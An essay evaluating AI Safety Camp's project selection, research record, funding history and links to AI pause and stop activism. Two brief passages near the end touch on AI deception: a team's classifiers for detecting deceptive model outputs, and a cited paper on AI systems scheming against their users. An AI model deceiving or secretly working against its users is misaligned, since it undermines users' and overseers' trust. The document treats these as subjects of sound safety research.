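The best-known successes came from earlier editions. In the 6th, Bushnaq and other participants studied modularity, the tendency of some neural networks to divide into parts with many connections inside each part and few between them. If researchers knew why this happens, they might be able to separate a network into parts and understand it one part at a time. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, gave the project $125,000. Bushnaq told donors that the work continued for two years after the camp, first with grant funding and then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

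In the 8th edition, Koen Holtman led a project on rules for high-risk AI. The EU's AI Act bans some high-risk systems from the market unless their makers show they have taken certain safety measures, which technical standards specify in detail. Holtman sat on the European committee writing the standards. The volunteers turned findings from the academic literature into draft text, in the committee's format, that Holtman and other members could propose. This gave newcomers an unusually short route to influencing regulation. The project became AI Standards Lab and received four grants totaling $594,000.

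Neither project was very eccentric. Modularity was a recognized topic in biology and machine learning, and Holtman was an expert with a seat on the relevant committee. The modularity project also ran in the only edition that relied on mentors, so it is weak evidence for the current format. Both projects support giving inexpensive, early help to work that has no results yet, but they are much weaker evidence for accepting strange premises.

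It is also unclear how much either project owed to the camp. Bushnaq thinks getting a job in AI safety would probably have taken at least a year longer without it, and might never have happened. Ariel Gil, who took part in Holtman's project and now works at AI Standards Lab, also estimates a delay of at least a year, and believes that the EU standards would have been "a lot weaker". They know their own careers best, but both were writing in support of a fundraiser, and people whose projects led nowhere had less reason to comment. Gil's claim about the standards is easier to check than the claims about careers, since someone could trace the volunteers' text through the committee's drafts. Without the camp, Holtman might have found other helpers and Bushnaq might have met the same collaborators in another program, but there is no way to test either possibility.

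### The exploration argument

Linsefors argues for trying everything because it is uncertain which approach to AI safety will work. Linsefors told donors it would be no surprise if someone thought most of the listed projects were "not that great", but expected people to disagree strongly about which ones were good. A hypothetical contest illustrates how such disagreement counts against an unusual proposal.

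Suppose that 30 proposals compete for ten places, and two reviewers score each one from 1 to 10. Ten are familiar and get a 7 and a 6. One is unusual and gets a 9 and a 2. The other 19 are weak. In the contest, the ten proposals with the highest averages get in. Under the minimum standard in this example, a proposal qualifies if at least one reviewer gives it 7 or more and neither expects it to do serious harm.

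| Proposal | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Average | Top-ten contest | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (ten of these) | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Unusual | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Weak (19 of these) | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | Rejected | Rejected |

A contest can make sense when places are limited. Suppose each familiar project reliably produces 6.5 units of value, while an unusual one has a 10% chance of producing 60 and otherwise produces nothing. The unusual project is worth 6 units on average, so with only ten places, the familiar ones should win. The minimum standard does better only because it allows an eleventh project. The camp has usually had room for every proposal that qualified, so the argument for admitting unusual projects is much stronger there than at a program with a fixed number of desks and stipends.

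Another reason to want variety is that familiar projects often share assumptions, and if those are false, they may all fail together. Ten unusual projects with a 10% chance each would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, but only if their chances were independent. Autostructures, AI 2037 and Farr's project came from one circle with a common philosophy, so admitting all three adds less variety than admitting three unrelated projects would.

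The camp's rule that one organizer can accept a project alone also has a drawback. Suppose two organizers judge independently, and each recognizes the value of a good but odd proposal 40% of the time and is wrongly impressed by a bad one 20% of the time. If both must agree, they will admit 16% of the good odd proposals and 4% of the bad ones. If either can accept, they will admit 64% of the good ones but also 36% of the bad ones. This is Goodhart's law again, since the more favorable of two opinions is often a mistake. In practice, each proposal now goes mainly to one organizer, so the 64% and 36% figures should both be lower.

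### The cost in volunteers' time

The $1,600 the camp spends on a project doesn't include the participants' time, which is worth more. If the 192 people chosen for the 10th edition each worked the 140 hours the camp asked of participants a year later, they gave about 27,000 hours, or 15 full-time working years. At $25 an hour, that time would be worth $672,000, about 17 times the $40,000 the organizers said they needed for an edition. The 16 people on Autostructures would have given 2,240 hours, more than one full-time working year.

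Valuing the time at a wage overstates the loss if, as Linsefors argues, many volunteers would otherwise have been studying alone. But the loss is real for a strong applicant with an offer from another program. In the project proposal, Kolb named the volunteers' time as the most obvious downside, and added that the project might steer members toward a line of research for years afterward and even influence other researchers. Whether that influence is good depends on whether soft optimization is promising. An organizer who admits an idea that is probably wrong therefore risks wasting volunteers' time and steering their later careers toward unpromising research.

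The gains may be concentrated enough in a few projects to justify admitting unconventional research. AI Safety Camp lists 11 projects that went on to receive grants, and three of them (the policy project, Landry's and modularity) account for about three-quarters of the money. Gil called the approach "hits based": a few large successes are meant to make up for many failures. However, the grants reflect what funders hoped for and don't measure whether the work made AI safer.

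### Evidence from science funding

Research on scientific grants supports part of the exploration argument. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real competition for medical research grants. They randomly assigned proposals to expert reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, and measured each proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword combinations were new to the published literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

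So expert reviewers do mark down novelty, as Linsefors would expect. But the experiment didn't measure how well the research later turned out, so the reviewers may sometimes have been right. The second finding is also relevant to the camp, where the organizer closest to a proposal's subject usually handles it. If the camp's organizers behaved like the medical reviewers, that closeness would make them stricter. But they also spend weeks improving a proposal, which probably makes them more lenient.

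*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined research articles published in 2001 across all scientific fields and counted an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had combined. Highly novel articles were more likely to end up among the most cited 1% in the long run. Their citation counts also varied more, they appeared in less prestigious journals, and they were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. Anyone judging the camp's unconventional projects after a year or two might therefore miss the best ones.

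The comparison has limits. Every article in that study had already passed peer review, while the camp's proposals are only plans, mostly from people with much less experience. An unusual combination of references is also different from a premise that most experts reject. And if powerful AI arrives soon, an idea that other researchers need ten years to appreciate may come too late to help.

Neither study examined training, where a failed idea is less of a loss because the team still learns from it. But newcomers also need good feedback, which is harder to get on an idea that only its inventor understands.

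Some funders have dealt with disagreement among reviewers by drawing lots. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal is workable and could transform its field, and a random draw then picks the winners from those that qualify. The British Academy began a similar draw for its small research grants in 2022. Liu, Choy, Clarke and colleagues (2020) surveyed Explorer Grant applicants, and 63% of the 126 who answered found the lottery acceptable, but only 40% favored using one for other kinds of grant. These results don't show whether lotteries fund better science.

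AI Safety Camp's minimum standard is already the first half of this system. If more proposals meet it than the organizers can support, they could draw lots among those proposals, giving unusual ones the same chance as familiar ones. They could also track the leads whose proposals lost the draw. If those leads found teams, grants and jobs as often as the winners, the camp would be adding little to what leads could do without it.

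## Criticism of rigor, the camp's record and the response of funders

AI Safety Camp's organizers do most of their checking before a project starts. Linsefors wrote in early 2025 that once the organizers accept a project, its lead runs it and they are only lightly involved. Critics have argued publicly since 2024 that too much weak work gets through, and some of the field's main funders have declined to pay for the camp.

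### Checks after acceptance

Leads have to work on their own projects. In the discussion under the January 2024 appeal by Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors, Linsefors explained that this takes more of their time but largely makes up for their having less experience than leads elsewhere. Leong found in the 10th edition that the weekly meetings also keep work from slipping. The teams present their results at the end. After the 9th edition, Ellen pointed donors to public recordings of the talks.

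These checks mostly catch teams that have stopped working. A team with a wrong basic idea can still meet every week, give a good talk in April and never hear from anyone who disagrees, because nobody outside the team has to approve the result.

Organizers occasionally set a condition for accepting a project. Ellen was undecided about Williams's project on writing to Congress and agreed to it on the condition that Williams recruit people with expertise in policy communication, which Williams did.

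The light supervision is partly due to limited funding. In its appeal for the 10th edition, AI Safety Camp described a $58,000 budget version in which two organizers would start the projects but have no time to support the teams continuously or evaluate the edition. A normal version, at $313,000, would pay three organizers for six months and allow more help throughout. In the same appeal, the camp listed "not being selective enough of projects" among the ways it could fail, and explained that the 9th edition's organizers, as volunteers, had settled for good enough.

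The 10th edition got most of the staff it wanted. Ellen's final report lists salaries of $110,000 for three organizers, not far below the $126,000 in the normal budget. Yet Linsefors described the organizers' light involvement just as that edition was starting, so it seems to be a choice as well as a way to save money.

### Few published papers

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, made the most detailed case against the camp in the 2024 discussion. Only two of the papers the camp listed as results dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Kwa considered this a poor rate, given that the 8th edition alone had 52 participants.

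Bushnaq, commenting as "Laplace", replied that the list had only eight papers going back to 2018. There were six in the first four years (1.5 a year) and two in the next two (one a year). Papers often take more than a year to appear, so this is no real evidence of a decline. It does show that the camp never produced many papers. NeurIPS did give one of the early ones, on reinforcement learning, a spotlight presentation. A year later, the list had one new paper, on preventing harmful fine-tuning.

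Linsefors replied that most of the camp's value comes from what people learn, and that many alumni have published a lot since. Ellen added that the organizers don't push teams toward selective journals or conferences, and that most of the AI safety research now considered groundbreaking first appeared outside them. Ellen counted about 50 research outputs from past editions, including forum posts, and invited critics to read some and judge the thinking.

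Kwa did look at one, the report on soft optimization by Gillen's team, because it cited Kwa's work. Kwa judged it slightly worse than a post of Kwa's that had taken nine person-weeks and wasn't quite good enough to publish, and estimated that Gillen's team had spent 24. A member of the team put the figure at 12 to 15, and added that they were beginners who worked about ten hours a week and spent much of that time learning the subject. By the team member's count, the report still took at least a third longer than Kwa's post. That seems respectable for a first project by part-time newcomers, but this is one reader's judgment of one project, made by comparison with the reader's own work.

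Kwa also defended peer review as a basic check that work is new, clearly explained and above some minimum quality. This check matters more for AI Safety Camp than the number of papers does. The organizers judge each proposal under its own assumptions, so a journal's reviewer may be the first person whose job is to question those assumptions. Skipping peer review is less risky for a team with a familiar premise, because other researchers have already debated it. Peer review is of little use to an advocacy project, which needs to have its effects measured instead.

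### Inexperienced leads and inexperienced teams

Kwa expected the strongest applicants to prefer MATS or jobs at AI companies and doubted that the camp made good use of experienced researchers' time. Linsefors conceded that the camp's participants are less talented on average, and asked how a program can go well if inexperienced people lead other inexperienced people.

Linsefors answered that leading a project is much easier than mentoring. A mentor has to be able to advise on a career or a whole field, while a lead needs one idea, a written plan that the organizers have helped improve, and time to do the work. On talent, Linsefors argued that to think only programs like MATS are worth running, you would have to believe both that only the top people matter and that such programs never reject anyone worth accepting. Linsefors was unsure about the first claim but found the second absurd, and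 noted that some camp participants later get into MATS.

The argument is sound as far as it goes. But a plan and a hardworking lead mainly solve the problem of organization, and a team may also need somebody who knows enough to say that its approach has already failed. It is unclear how often mentors did this in earlier editions. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (Steiner, 2022), which draws on interviews with participants and mentors, reports that mentoring was worth surprisingly little to the participants. Most mentors put in few hours, left the decisions to the team and served mainly as proofreaders of the final report. The camp may therefore have lost little when it stopped looking for mentors. (MATS mentors may do far more, so this doesn't show that mentoring is useless.)

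Steiner also observed that a short, fixed schedule suits work that resembles engineering, where people can plan the steps, but that conceptual work involves a lot of flailing around. A team may still be doing that when the edition ends. Many of the camp's strangest projects are conceptual, and many of their leads are new to leading.

Others in the discussion thought the low cost settled the matter. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research who took part in the 6th edition, thought the camp had lower-quality projects than MATS and was less useful overall, but was about 50 times cheaper. When another commenter questioned that figure, Linsefors took it to mean the cost per participant, which was between $600 and $3,000 at the camp and, at a guess, around $50,000 at MATS, a ratio of between 17 and 83. The 10th edition spent $189,000, or $5,900 per project and just under $1,000 for each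 of its 192 team members. The cost per team member would make Hobbhahn's figure about right. The figure of $1,600 per project for the following year counted only new donations. The organizers also planned to use $21,000 in savings, which brought the minimum budget to about $2,440 per project. The 10th edition cost more mainly because it included $76,000 in stipends and paid three organizers instead of two.

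Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021 and found the camp somewhat useful, guessed that even someone 80% convinced that only top talent matters should think it worth running. He accepted that some participants would waste their time on useless projects.

### Is it still the same program?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund before what he recalled as the 2023 edition (the 8th). Another commenter copied his explanation into the 2024 discussion. Because the new format depended so heavily on the leads, he mostly assessed them and their teams directly. He was unexcited about almost all of them, and the leads seemed to him much worse than in past years. He considered funding only the good teams, but decided there were too few and recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp, but did not think the results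 of those editions were much of a guide to the new ones.

That reasoning is fair in principle. The 2023 change affected where the ideas came from and who picked the teams, either of which could easily affect quality. The most enthusiastic alumni, including Bushnaq and Hobbhahn, also came from the 6th edition, which had mentors. Bushnaq replied that people praised the other early editions even though those mostly lacked established mentors too, so whatever made them work could still be present. Bushnaq looked briefly at the 2024 projects and was surprised to find them no worse on average than those of the 6th edition, given that no established mentor had proposed them.

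Linsefors told AI Safety Camp's donors that Habryka's view was one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of each other's work. A program open to many kinds of project will naturally contain only a few that Habryka likes. Linsefors also suggested that the new format might have changed Habryka's judgment of the camp without changing its quality.

In the 2024 discussion, Ellen said it would be worrying if later editions had led to fewer papers, grants and jobs relative to their size. The camp's figures allow a rough comparison for grants. By January 2025, eight projects from the 60 teams in the first seven editions had received grants (13%), compared with three from the 40 teams in the 8th and 9th (7.5%). The later teams had less time to find money, and with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. Grant money per team rose from about $12,700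 to $15,400, but 97% of the later money went to Holtman's project on standards for high-risk AI.

Holtman's project ran in the edition that Habryka apparently judged too weak to fund. A funder who had paid for the whole edition would have gotten good value for the money. This doesn't prove the evaluation wrong, since the project may have been among the few that Habryka liked.

Habryka went further in the discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, reporting that many people near the camp had said it had got worse. Habryka thought the record of the last few editions was negative, though not purely so and "not with great confidence". Bushnaq took this seriously but had not heard it from anyone else, and both Bushnaq and Linsefors asked for details. Ellen considered the 3rd and 4th editions, both well before the new format, the lowest in quality. Ellen ran the 3rd while burned out, and the 4th had to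 move online when the pandemic began. A 3rd edition project on modelling cooperation nonetheless later received $240,000 from funders.

### Hesitation about one organizer

When Linsefors asked whether people were avoiding the camp because of Ellen, Habryka said yes. Habryka knew of at least three or four conversations in which people considering the camp had substantial hesitations because of Ellen, and would personally advise against joining for the same reason. Ellen was also Habryka's main reason for not supporting the camp, and Habryka might otherwise have considered filling its funding gap. Habryka objected to Ellen's arguments, presumably those about controlling AGI, as incomprehensible and too confidently stated, but called campaigning against AI reasonable and good.

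Kwa had raised a related concern a year earlier. Kwa was 90% sure that the writing by Landry that Ellen kept sharing was worthless, and worried that someone who promoted it might not be able to recognize good research. Kwa added that this was not an attack on Ellen's character, and that Ellen might have contributed substantially to the camp's success.

Linsefors answered that Ellen had so far accepted no project that Linsefors would have rejected, so it was hard to see how Ellen's views could have lowered the quality of the projects. This is a good reply to Kwa, but Linsefors's own standard was low, so the agreement shows only that Ellen's projects met it. The agreement also predates the 11th edition, when Ellen and Kralisch chose the projects without Linsefors.

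The reply doesn't address whether people stay away from the camp. Application numbers are some evidence. AI Safety Camp counted 229 applications for 2022, 219 for 2023, 222 for 2024 and 405 for the 10th edition in 2025, so Ellen's reputation clearly wasn't keeping large numbers of newcomers away. But Habryka was talking about well-informed acquaintances, and a few dozen experienced people could avoid the camp without visibly changing the total. These are also the people best placed to lead a project or tell a team that its idea is wrong. Asking researchers who have considered leading a project why they decided against it would show how common the hesitation is.

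Ellen objected that Habryka had judged a person without first discussing the disagreement, and that readers would trust the judgment because of Habryka's standing. Habryka answered that people had already spent many hours giving Ellen feedback on the arguments.

Bushnaq's account is the most interesting here because Bushnaq discussed Ellen's case against controllable AGI at length and rejected it. In the 2024 discussion, Bushnaq wrote that Ellen was already posting such material during the 6th edition and that "the program was still fantastic". Bushnaq gave €5,000 around that time and has since given $5,500 toward the 11th edition. Bushnaq's case shows that a person can think Ellen badly wrong on the technical question and still learn a great deal at the camp, though it can't show that nobody was put off.

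### What the record can show

Alumni testimony is the most plentiful evidence, and a fair amount of it is recent. Karl von Wendt, who joined a team in 2022 and led one in 2023, told AI Safety Camp's donors that he learned a tremendous amount in both roles. Orpheus Lummis took part in 2024 and led a project in 2025. Mir, Williams and Gil also describe editions with the new format, so Habryka's point about the change doesn't invalidate all the praise. The testimony shows that some people found the camp very useful under the new format, and explains how. It can't show what share of participants felt that way, because nearly all of it comes from people who chose to comment on a fundraiser.

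The one regret that Linsefors reported came from the 8th edition, the first with the new format. One regret among 52 participants would be an excellent result if Linsefors had asked them all, but people who regret spending three months on a program don't always tell the organizer.

Steiner's interviews are more independent, since the organizers did not speak with Steiner before publication. Participants were quite positive, and valued what they learned about AI less than finding out whether the work suited them. Some decided that it didn't, which Steiner counts as a kind of success. Steiner also recognized that it is hard to credit the camp for participants' careers, because people who apply are already becoming more involved in AI safety and many would have continued anyway. The interviews all predate the 2023 change.

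In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tracked 101 participants from the 4th to 6th editions and estimated that 5 to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp. The organizers commissioned the assessment, which has no comparison group and does not measure the results of the new format.

Publications and grants can show that somebody outside the camp valued the work, and there are now a few of each from after 2023. Like the testimony, they can't show what the same people would have done without the camp. The leads of the 10th edition turned away more than 200 applicants, so someone could estimate this by comparing the careers of those who barely missed a place with those who barely got one. Comparing all the rejected applicants with all the accepted ones would overstate the camp's effect, since the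 leads presumably chose the stronger candidates.

### Funders as a second filter

Lenient selection at the start matters less if projects must meet a higher standard later, as they must when they seek grants to continue. Grantmakers can also judge projects better than the organizers could, because they can look at results instead of plans. AI Safety Camp lists 11 projects that received follow-up grants, out of about 100 teams in its first nine editions. The list may be incomplete, and some teams surely never applied, but most projects evidently ended without a grant.

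This filter reflects the funders' own preferences. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied $715,000 of the $1.38 million, slightly more than half, including all the money for the work on uncontrollability. The Long-Term Future Fund supplied $179,000. An unconventional project therefore depends a good deal on whether one funder likes it. The filter also comes too late to save the volunteers any time, and it can't stop an advocacy project that needs no money.

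Funders have judged the camp as a whole more harshly than some of its projects. The Long-Term Future Fund gave the camp $85,000 in 2021, but stopped after Habryka's evaluation and has not been a regular supporter since. It did give $10,000 to VAISU, an online conference on AI safety that was a project in the camp's 9th edition. Open Philanthropy also turned the camp down, although it gave $200,000 to Holtman's project. The head of the team responsible said the organizers' involvement in Stop AI protests had played no part in the decision. Ellen was unwilling to choose research topics to please a funder, and thought the camp didn't fit Open Philanthropy's programs, which favored university courses and highly selected young people.

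Some of AI Safety Camp's earlier grants had come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The camp set aside $255,000 in case it had to pay the money back, and froze a year's salary for three staff. When it applied for new grants, the same person evaluated it for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the two funders' opinions may not have been independent. The evaluator was too busy for a full assessment, but guessed that they would not be very interested in most of the projects.

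The organizers turned to small donors on Manifund, where a project gets nothing unless pledges reach a minimum. For the 10th edition the minimum was $28,000, and they needed a two-week extension to reach it. Ellen's account on the site records the following gifts for the last three appeals:

| Edition | Raised on Manifund | Number of gifts | Share from the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th (2025) | $68,463 | 35 | 44% |
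| 11th (2026) | $45,185 | 25 | 71% |
| 12th (2027) | $40,290 | 5 | Over 99% |

Austin Chen of Manifund praised the first of these appeals for drawing in many community members rather than a single large donation "from established funders". By the 12th edition, one gift of $40,000 made up nearly all the money raised. The number of donors has fallen more than the total raised, so the camp now depends more on the judgment of a few donors, much as it once depended on that of a few grantmakers.

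Many of these donors weighed one another's judgment as much as the camp itself. Chen gave $1,000 to the 11th edition and told AI Safety Camp that the decision relied mostly on what others had written online. Chen didn't give more partly because of the stop/pause projects, Linsefors's upcoming departure, and confusion about why other donors weren't more enthusiastic. Another donor, Jason, had the same question but pledged $500, since the pledge would count only if others together offered about 30 times as much. Bushnaq was inclined to ignore the usual funders' views entirely, arguing that they had doubted the camp since before its first edition and had been wrong each time.

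Donors also questioned the budget. A commenter on *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt Ellen, 2025) suspected that stipends made up most of the cost and little of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that stipends were 76% of the full budget and agreed that they provided not much more than 20% of the value. Stipends were therefore the organizers' lowest priority, although Linsefors thought those for people in low-income countries were probably worth the money.

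The Survival and Flourishing Fund has kept supporting the camp, but not steadily. It paid for stipends in the 9th edition. In the following round, advisers who can make small grants on its behalf gave $30,000, but the camp got no main grant. AI Safety Camp reported two pieces of feedback, one from "a big believer in this project" and one explaining that the fund had about 100 applicants and not enough money. The fund then offered to match donations up to $110,000. AI Safety Camp took this as a sign of confidence, and it does suggest some, but the amount the camp gets from a match also depends on other donors. AI Safety Camp later reported that $90,000 of the match remained, which is consistent with the $20,000 it had raised on a second donation site. If all the Manifund gifts for the 12th edition qualified too, donations and matching money together would come to about $120,000.

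That second site gave donors a say in what they paid for. Ellen had earlier resisted dividing the budget by area, fearing that it would split the organizers into factions that each raised money for themselves and leave one organizer earning less than another. The camp had told large donors that it was open to earmarking, and it now set out three tracks. Track A, for gifts of at least $5,000, went to an area of the donor's choice, such as interpretability or stop/pause organizing. Track B paid for the organizers' time to guide new projects and examine their core assumptions, and would go toward a third organizer if it raised more than $40,000. Track C left the choice to the organizers.

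Donors could now fund the research without the campaigns, or the reverse. Of the first $20,000, two donors together gave $15,000 for stop/pause projects and one gave $5,000 without conditions. The camp reported nothing for research or for closer guidance. This was the opposite of what Chen's doubts would suggest, but three donors are too few to establish a trend. Their choices also did not apply to the matching money, which the camp intended to spend on stipends for people in low-income countries, teams' expenses and a $10,000 raise in salaries.

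## Research and activism in the same program

Donors to AI Safety Camp can now choose to fund research or campaigns, but the two still share a name, a website and a small team of organizers. Combining the two may lead people who campaign for a conclusion to skew their research toward it, and may make outsiders trust the camp's researchers less. It may also put off some participants and donors while attracting others, and it may help researchers and activists catch each other's mistakes.

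Chen hesitated in 2025 because Chen thought demands to stop or pause AI create polarization. Chen told AI Safety Camp that, if forced to choose a side, Chen might well prefer to have AGI sooner. Ellen asked whether the polarization came from the demand itself or from how people pursue it. Ellen also argued that slower development gives alignment researchers more time, so they have no reason to see activists as opponents. Linsefors thought it good to oppose AI development "in a minimally polarising way", but did not see leaving it unopposed as an option, because researchers did not seem on track to solve alignment in time.

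Ellen's argument shows that research and activism can have compatible goals. But it can't reassure people who want AGI sooner, because they see the extra time as a drawback. People with compatible goals can also fall out over tactics, as PauseAI and Stop AI have.

### Research isn't neutral either

Ellen thinks the tension starts when alignment researchers help the companies. In the reply to Chen, Ellen cited researchers at OpenAI who said publicly and confidently that they could make AGI safe, and others whose shallow alignment techniques made products easier to sell. Ellen worries that the camp's alumni could do the same by promoting a weak solution or selling it to a company. The company could then use it for safety-washing, which in Ellen's view lets it avoid the harder job of limiting what its systems are for.

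*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes a subtler version. Whereas tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, AI companies warn that theirs could be catastrophic, then present their safety research as the reason they should build it, and quickly, before someone worse does.

A company can use the same research for safety or for safety-washing. In the 10th edition, a team found that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity could detect deception about as well as a second language model acting as a judge. Suppose a company installs such a detector and it catches 90% of deceptive answers. If the model gives a million answers a day and one in 10,000 is deceptive, ten deceptive answers will still get through each day. The volunteers who built the detector have no say in what the company does next. It could delay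 its product until it has dealt with those ten, which would be using the research for safety, or it could advertise the 90% and release the product anyway, which would be closer to safety-washing.

Training researchers also supplies the companies with staff. The organizers told donors that they consider positions at OpenAI "net negative" and are seriously concerned about jobs at other companies trying to build AGI. Yet their incomplete list of positions alumni later took includes a job at OpenAI, a job and two internships at DeepMind, and a contract at Anthropic. It also includes two jobs at PauseAI and a founder role at Stop AI, both groups trying to stop these companies. Ellen told Chen that the jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind would be a reason not to donate.

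The organizers gave no detailed argument for calling these jobs "net negative", and the label probably isn't true of every position. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry if they want to study the best models. Some later take what they learned to other organizations, as Jacob Hilton did when he left OpenAI. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Whether a job does harm depends on the work, who would otherwise have done it, and what the person does next. Linsefors's claim that much of the field is "way too friendly" with the companies is more cautious, and it could be true even if many of the jobs are worthwhile.

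So closing the stop/pause area wouldn't make the camp neutral, because the camp would still be training people the companies want to hire and would have fewer people around who object.

### Do advocates bend the findings?

The way Ellen chooses projects favors research that supports a pause. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, Ellen describes accepting projects that are "well-scoped around an aim to robustly help pause/stop AI". A team may investigate how to bring about a pause, but a proposal to find out whether a pause would backfire wouldn't obviously qualify. This is reasonable for a campaign, which has to start from a goal, but it becomes a problem when the project also produces evidence that other people are supposed to rely on.

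Ellen's essay also says there is dignity in safety researchers telling the public that they did their best and found that keeping autonomous AI safe is an intractable problem. Researchers who had established that the problem is intractable should announce it. But most safety researchers don't believe they have, and an organizer who hopes for that announcement is not the ideal judge of whether the evidence supports it.

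Yakko's project for Stop AI shows how a campaign can turn uncertainty into a conclusion. Its summary reasoned that nobody can have experimental evidence, before building superintelligence, that it will stay safe forever. If it would also be impossible to shut down, the summary continued, "we have to assume" that the control problem can't be solved. The premises may well be right, and they are a good argument for caution. But a lack of proof that something is safe doesn't show that making it safe is impossible. People may decide to act as if it were, but that is a decision about risk. (The summary also appealed to theoretical limits on control, which is a separate argument and would have to stand on its own.)

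The research teams' publications look better, because two teams published findings less useful to a campaign than they could have. Petillo led the 10th edition's project on language models as simulators and, a year later, the project to model a pause treaty for PauseAI and its allies. The simulators team concluded that language models are less likely to pursue alien goals relentlessly than many people assume, whereas someone bending research toward a pause would want the models to look as dangerous as possible. Ellen's own team on the hashiness model set out to prove that AGI can't be contained, but ended by reporting an open question about how fast the difficulty grows.

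Two projects are too few to show that bias is rare. Bias could also affect which questions people ask, which is harder to see in the results. García Toro was on the Growing PauseAI team in the 10th edition and led the study of the emotional risks of chatbots in the next. There is nothing wrong with this, and campaigners often know a subject well, but readers of the study would want to know about it, just as they would want to know if the lead had worked for a chatbot company.

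Researchers with no link to a campaign have biases too. The newsletter Transformer cites a paper on "scheming", meaning AI systems secretly working against their users. The paper warns that researchers worried about AI may read too much into signs of scheming, and compares this with the mistakes of scientists who studied language in apes fifty years ago. AI companies have the opposite bias. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for publishing claims about how good AI will be was much lower there than for discussing its downsides. An advocate's commitment is at least easy to spot, so readers can allow for it.

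### Experiments on advocacy and trust

Several experiments have tested whether scientists lose credibility when they take sides. None of them involved AI safety.

*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher, Myers, Vraga and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 1,235 Americans read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts, chosen at random. The posts ranged from a plain report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six groups, including the one that read a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal power plants. It was lower only in the group that read a call to build more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the groups.

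With about 206 people per group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was larger than about 0.28 standard deviations. The result therefore rules out a collapse in trust but not a modest loss. The nuclear result suggests that the particular policy matters more than advocacy itself.

Party politics seems to do more damage. In October 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment in which a random selection of more than 4,000 Americans were told about the endorsement. Donald Trump's supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less, trusted scientists in general less, and were much less likely to ask for the journal's articles on vaccines when offered them. Biden supporters' trust in the journal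 rose slightly at most, and hardly anyone changed their opinion of the candidates.

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found a similar loss of credibility for individuals. They examined the Twitter posts of about 98,000 scientists, then asked Americans to rate invented profiles of academics with different political leanings. People rated the politically neutral academics most credible. Stronger political posts reduced a scientist's credibility more, particularly among readers with opposing political views.

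Still, 52% of the 71,922 people surveyed for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede, Berger and colleagues, 2025) agreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy. The public may welcome a scientist's advice on policy but object when the scientist supports a party.

On this evidence, a researcher at the camp who publicly favored a pause would probably lose little credibility with the general public, as long as the issue stayed separate from party politics. Demanding a permanent ban might damage credibility more, if people react to it as they did to the nuclear plants. But the experiments are only loosely comparable to the camp, for three reasons. The scientists in them did the advocating themselves, while most of the camp's researchers only share a program with people who do. The audience that matters most to a new researcher is a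 few hundred grantmakers, employers and colleagues, who know far more about the subject than survey respondents do. And climate science had decades of peer-reviewed work behind it. As Transformer points out, the AI safety field has built its own institutions outside the universities and given up some of the trust that comes with academic checks, so its researchers may have less established trust to rely on.

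Al Ramiah's survey experiments in the 11th edition could have provided more relevant evidence, but no results are known. Even good results would be about campaign messages, not research, so they would not settle whether the camp's activists harm its researchers.

A survey could easily test that question. All respondents would read the same technical finding by the same invented author. For a random half, the author's biography would mention that the program behind the research also hosts a group that blocks the doors of AI companies. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 800 people. A smaller survey of grantmakers and AI researchers could only detect larger effects, but would be more useful to the camp.

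### The links with Stop AI

Stop AI is the hardest case for the policy of hosting both kinds of work. The camp's links with the group were public. *AI Safety Camp 10*, the list of projects for the 10th edition, included one meant to be "an engine for mobilisation of the Stop AI campaign", and a team carried it out in early 2025. The organizers told donors that year that Ellen was helping to start Stop AI projects. They also counted a Stop AI founder among their alumni, but didn't name the person. In November 2025 they advertised Yakko's project to recruit local organizers.

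Two former PauseAI activists founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI would not let them break the law. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, police arrested three Stop AI protesters in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group has also been extremely hostile to the rest of the AI safety field. That same month, one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and insulted the speaker and the audience. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, supplies much of the field's money. In April, a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about AI.

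On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its employees in San Francisco to stay inside after receiving a threat that it attributed to a man from Stop AI (WIRED, *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*). Stop AI said publicly that the man had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. The group had expelled him and warned the police and the major AI companies. Goldman (2026) identifies him in the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* as one of the group's two founders. The member he allegedly assaulted was Yakko, who had become the group's leader in October.

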